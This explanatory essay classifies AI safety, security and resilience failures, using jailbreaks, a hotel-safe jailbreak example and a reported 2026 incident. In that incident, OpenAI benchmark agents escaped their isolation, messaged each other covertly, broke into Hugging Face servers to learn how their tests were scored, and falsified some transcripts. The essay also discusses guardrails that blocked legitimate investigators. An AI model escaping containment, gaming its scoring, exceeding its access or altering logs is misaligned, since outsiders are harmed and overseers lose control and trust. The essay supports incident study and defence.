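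No single safeguard was best at all three of preventing harm, allowing ordinary tasks and working quickly. It also isn't obvious when to intervene. Checking the instruction can stop the robot before it moves, but that is when the least information is available about what the robot will do. More is known when each action is checked, but the robot may already have carried out part of its plan. It could be holding an open bottle, for example, and need a safe place to put it down.

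## Which failures belong to more than one category, and when do the aims conflict?

In the kitchen example, the cleaning fluid could end up in the wrong place because the model confused two bottles or because someone stuck a misleading label on one. Safety, security and resilience failures can also cause one another.

An attack can cause harm, as when a hacker takes over a car and it hits someone. Qi and colleagues note that an attack does not always cause harm. A thief who copies a car's location history has broken its security, but the car still drives normally.

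A safety defect can give an attacker an opening. Lin and colleagues give the example of someone exploiting a model's predictable bias to spread disinformation. Attackers can also exploit the package names that coding models invent. Even a good safety feature needs protection, because a saboteur who can trigger an emergency stop can halt a factory.

Poor recovery can make either kind of failure worse, as it did when the Cruise car began to move with a pedestrian underneath. A repair can also lead to new failures. Lin and colleagues warn that a patch for one weakness may create another.

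### Is a jailbreak a security failure?

Lin and colleagues classify jailbreaks as security failures because of the user's intention, while Qi and colleagues do so because the guardrail has failed. Critics of jailbreak research often argue that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be useful. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, so its failure matters even if the answer does little harm. They also expect the answers to become more dangerous as models improve, and want developers to learn how to protect guardrails before then.

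But a user who jailbreaks a chatbot may not have compromised anything. He logs in with his own account and types a message, as the company invites users to do. He doesn't read anyone else's data or alter any files, and the service keeps working for everyone else. According to Lin and colleagues, a security problem involves an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability, and this case seems to lack an asset.

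One reply is that their definition of an asset includes "the critical functions the AI performs". If refusing dangerous requests is a critical function, the jailbreak has compromised an asset. This is persuasive as long as "critical" has a limit. Otherwise, tricking a shop's chatbot into writing a rude poem about the shop would also be a security breach. A sensible limit would be to count only functions that someone depends on for protection.

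Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to open a certain model of hotel safe without its code, but explains it after a user claims to be writing a film about a robbery. The user might be a hotel guest curious about his own safe who does nothing with the answer, or a thief who opens six safes that night.

| Test | Curious guest | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone intend an attack? (Lin and colleagues) | Unclear | Yes, so it is a security failure |
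| Did the guardrail break? (Qi and colleagues) | Yes, so it is a security failure | Yes, so it is a security failure |
| Did anyone suffer harm? | No | Yes, six guests lost their property |

The guest's intentions make him hard to classify. Lin and colleagues define an adversary as someone who seeks to "cause harm, achieve unauthorized objectives, or disrupt operations". He meant no harm, but he wanted an answer the developer had tried to withhold, which might count as an unauthorised objective.

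Asking whether the guardrail broke is more practical for the developer. The two conversations are identical, so the developer can't tell the guest from the thief, but it can repair the guardrail either way. The guest's conversation is also a useful warning, because the next person to try the same trick may be a thief.

Intention matters more to the police and the courts. Qi and colleagues explain that in the United States, a company that released a model without guardrails could be liable for the resulting harm. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the guardrails, a court might decide that the company didn't cause the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled best practice for resisting such attacks. This part of the law is still unclear.

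### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the system was made up of OpenAI's own agents.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they shared a service for installing software and found ways to use it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

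OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version didn't include that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

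This was a security breach for Hugging Face. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained credentials and copied private data, though the company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. OpenAI had a safety failure, because a system under its control had harmed outsiders. It also had a security failure, because the agents broke into some of its own research infrastructure. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

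Human malice is a poor test for classifying the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that "no human directed" the agents' dangerous actions, so the attack would probably count as an accident under Jore's criterion, which requires a malicious cause. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, states and insiders as examples of adversaries, and the agents are none of these. Yet Hugging Face had to respond as it would to any other intruder, and reported the attack to law enforcement.

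Whether the agents were malicious doesn't settle the matter. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found no malicious intent, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI had intended, rather than malicious goals. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, which makes it different from an ordinary malfunction such as a worn brake.

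Investigators can more easily establish whether the agents had authority, because this does not require deciding what, if anything, a language model intends. Hugging Face had not permitted the agents to enter its private systems, and OpenAI had not permitted them to leave the test environment. Some of the passwords they used were valid, but that did not give them permission.

### Containment and recovery

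Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected parts of its system and replaced the credentials the agents had obtained. It also improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared software service. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness that the agents had exploited. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents reached the internet by another route.

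In late May, another team had noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They restored the software service but not the agents' isolation, which protected everyone outside.

A new alert on 19 July led to a much broader response. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and initially blocked all outgoing network access from the test environment. On 20 July it compared the credentials it had found with Hugging Face's records and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

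By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Containment therefore includes finding every running copy of a model, much as the furniture shop had to find every copy of the false refund page.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In its tests after the incident, running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

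These estimates come from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess its safeguards or its recovery, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

### Openness and refusal

Customers and researchers need details about a system to check a company's claims about it, but attackers can use the same details. Lin and colleagues note that greater transparency can help engineers detect manipulation but can also reveal a model's vulnerabilities. ExploitGym's paper and code are public, so other researchers can examine the benchmark. OpenAI's agents used the code to work out the expected answers, and the paper led them to believe they also had to deceive the scoring program.

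They also exploited weaknesses that nobody had published, so secrecy alone would not have stopped them. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works and keep only the key secret. A benchmark's developers could similarly publish their methods but keep the information that generates the answers private. Companies can also delay publishing a weakness until it has been repaired. OpenAI privately reported the weaknesses in the software service to JFrog, which makes it, and helped check the patches.

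Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, responded to the incident by arguing that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (Cloud Security Alliance). The investigation partly supports him, because the two companies identified the attacker by comparing evidence. But they compared it privately, so their success is stronger evidence for sharing information with those affected than for publishing everything.

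Stricter refusals can also prevent some harm while withholding help from people who need it. Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The providers' guardrails blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands, because the guardrails couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on their own computers.

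Most people who ask about attacks may have legitimate reasons, so even a fairly accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than criminal ones. Suppose criminals send 1,000 out of a million such requests. A filter that blocks 95 per cent of the criminal requests and 2 per cent of the others will stop 950 criminal requests and 19,980 legitimate ones. A stricter filter that raises those rates to 99 and 10 per cent will stop 40 more criminal requests and 79,920 more legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile if any of the 40 could lead to mass deaths, but probably not if they are about opening hotel safes.

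Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, which is easier for an AI company than for a small hospital. A provider could instead verify the identity of security professionals and give them broader access, though criminals would then have a reason to steal those professionals' accounts. Hugging Face's experience is a single case, so it can't show how often guardrails obstruct investigators.

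### Logs and fast updates

Detailed logs allowed Hugging Face to reconstruct the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of how it recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs in an environment they had used and matched them with its own records. The actions took place over about four and a half days. Using AI, Hugging Face completed in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

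The logs also referred to credentials, which an outside provider would have received if its guardrails had not blocked the analysis. Hugging Face kept the credentials private by running GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Chat logs create a similar risk. Qi and colleagues describe a flaw in Amazon's business assistant, Q, that let an attacker's hidden instructions produce a link that would send the chat history to the attacker if the user clicked it. Private chat data can also leak without an attacker, as some ChatGPT users' conversation titles did in 2023.

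If the pharmacy advises 50,000 customers a year and keeps every conversation for a year, in case it has to warn someone about a wrong dose, a thief could obtain the records of all 50,000. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, a thief could obtain the records of only about 4,100, but the pharmacy would have no conversations to consult if it discovered an error six weeks later and needed to warn customers. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the conversations after 30 days but keep each customer's phone number, the product and the dose for a year, although even this shorter record could reveal an illness.

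Logs are also less useful if the system can alter them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, although only on a small scale. Developers should therefore keep a separate record that the agents can't access.

Security and safety can conflict over when to install an update. A security team wants to install a fix before attackers exploit the weakness, but the evidence that the old version was safe may not apply to the new one. If the pharmacy updated its assistant every week and a pharmacist checked 3,000 conversations for each version, that would be 156,000 checks a year, about three times the pharmacy's number of customers.

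The events of early July show the danger of returning to work too soon after a fix. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing before establishing that the agents could no longer get out. This is evidence of an incomplete repair, not of a security update that made a safe system dangerous.

Making the fix outside the part that needs safety testing can reduce the conflict. When Sprint blocked the attack on Jeeps in its own network, it didn't change the software in the cars, so earlier tests of their brakes remained valid. The conflict is harder to reduce if the fix involves retraining a language model, because retraining can change answers that have nothing to do with the attack. Lin and colleagues warn that training a model to resist attacks may reduce its accuracy or fairness on ordinary inputs. A limit on what the assistant can access is usually easier to test than a retrained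 model.

A company can also switch off the affected function until it has tested the repair. After the July incident, OpenAI kept ExploitGym disabled and reviewed other work before letting it resume. OpenAI says the security work and delays have been costly, but the earlier, quicker restart had left Hugging Face exposed.

### How to classify an incident

An investigator can classify an incident as a safety incident if it caused harm, and as a security incident if a person or program acted without authority, even without a malicious motive. Resilience concerns what function the system lost and how people restored it. One incident can have several labels, and the labels can differ between the organisations involved.

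These labels don't explain why an incident happened. The Decoder reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants investigators to also ask which safeguards were active, whether an agent tried to deceive people and whether its training had reinforced the behaviour.

Suppose a hospital uses ten robots to carry medicines from its pharmacy to the wards. An outside technician has permission to read the robots' fault reports, but discovers that his password also lets him edit their map. He marks a corridor as closed so that he can repair a lift, then forgets to reopen it. The robots stop in front of a fire door and make no deliveries for three hours. Nurses deliver half the medicines on time by hand, but one patient waits an extra hour for a painkiller.

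| Question | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| What harm occurred? | A patient was in pain for an extra hour, and the blocked fire door was a hazard | Safety |
| Did anyone act without authority? | Yes, the technician changed a map that he had permission only to read about in fault reports | Security |
| What function did the hospital lose? | Half its deliveries for three hours, equal to 1.5 hours of full service | Resilience |
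| How did people restore it? | Staff loaded the previous day's map, but the technician's password can still change it | Resilience, with the repair incomplete |

The technician meant no harm, so a hospital that counted only malicious acts as security failures would miss this one and might leave his password unchanged. If the hospital had given him permission to edit the map, the incident would not have been a security failure. But the patient would still have waited for the painkiller, and the hospital would still need a way to detect that its robots had stopped.
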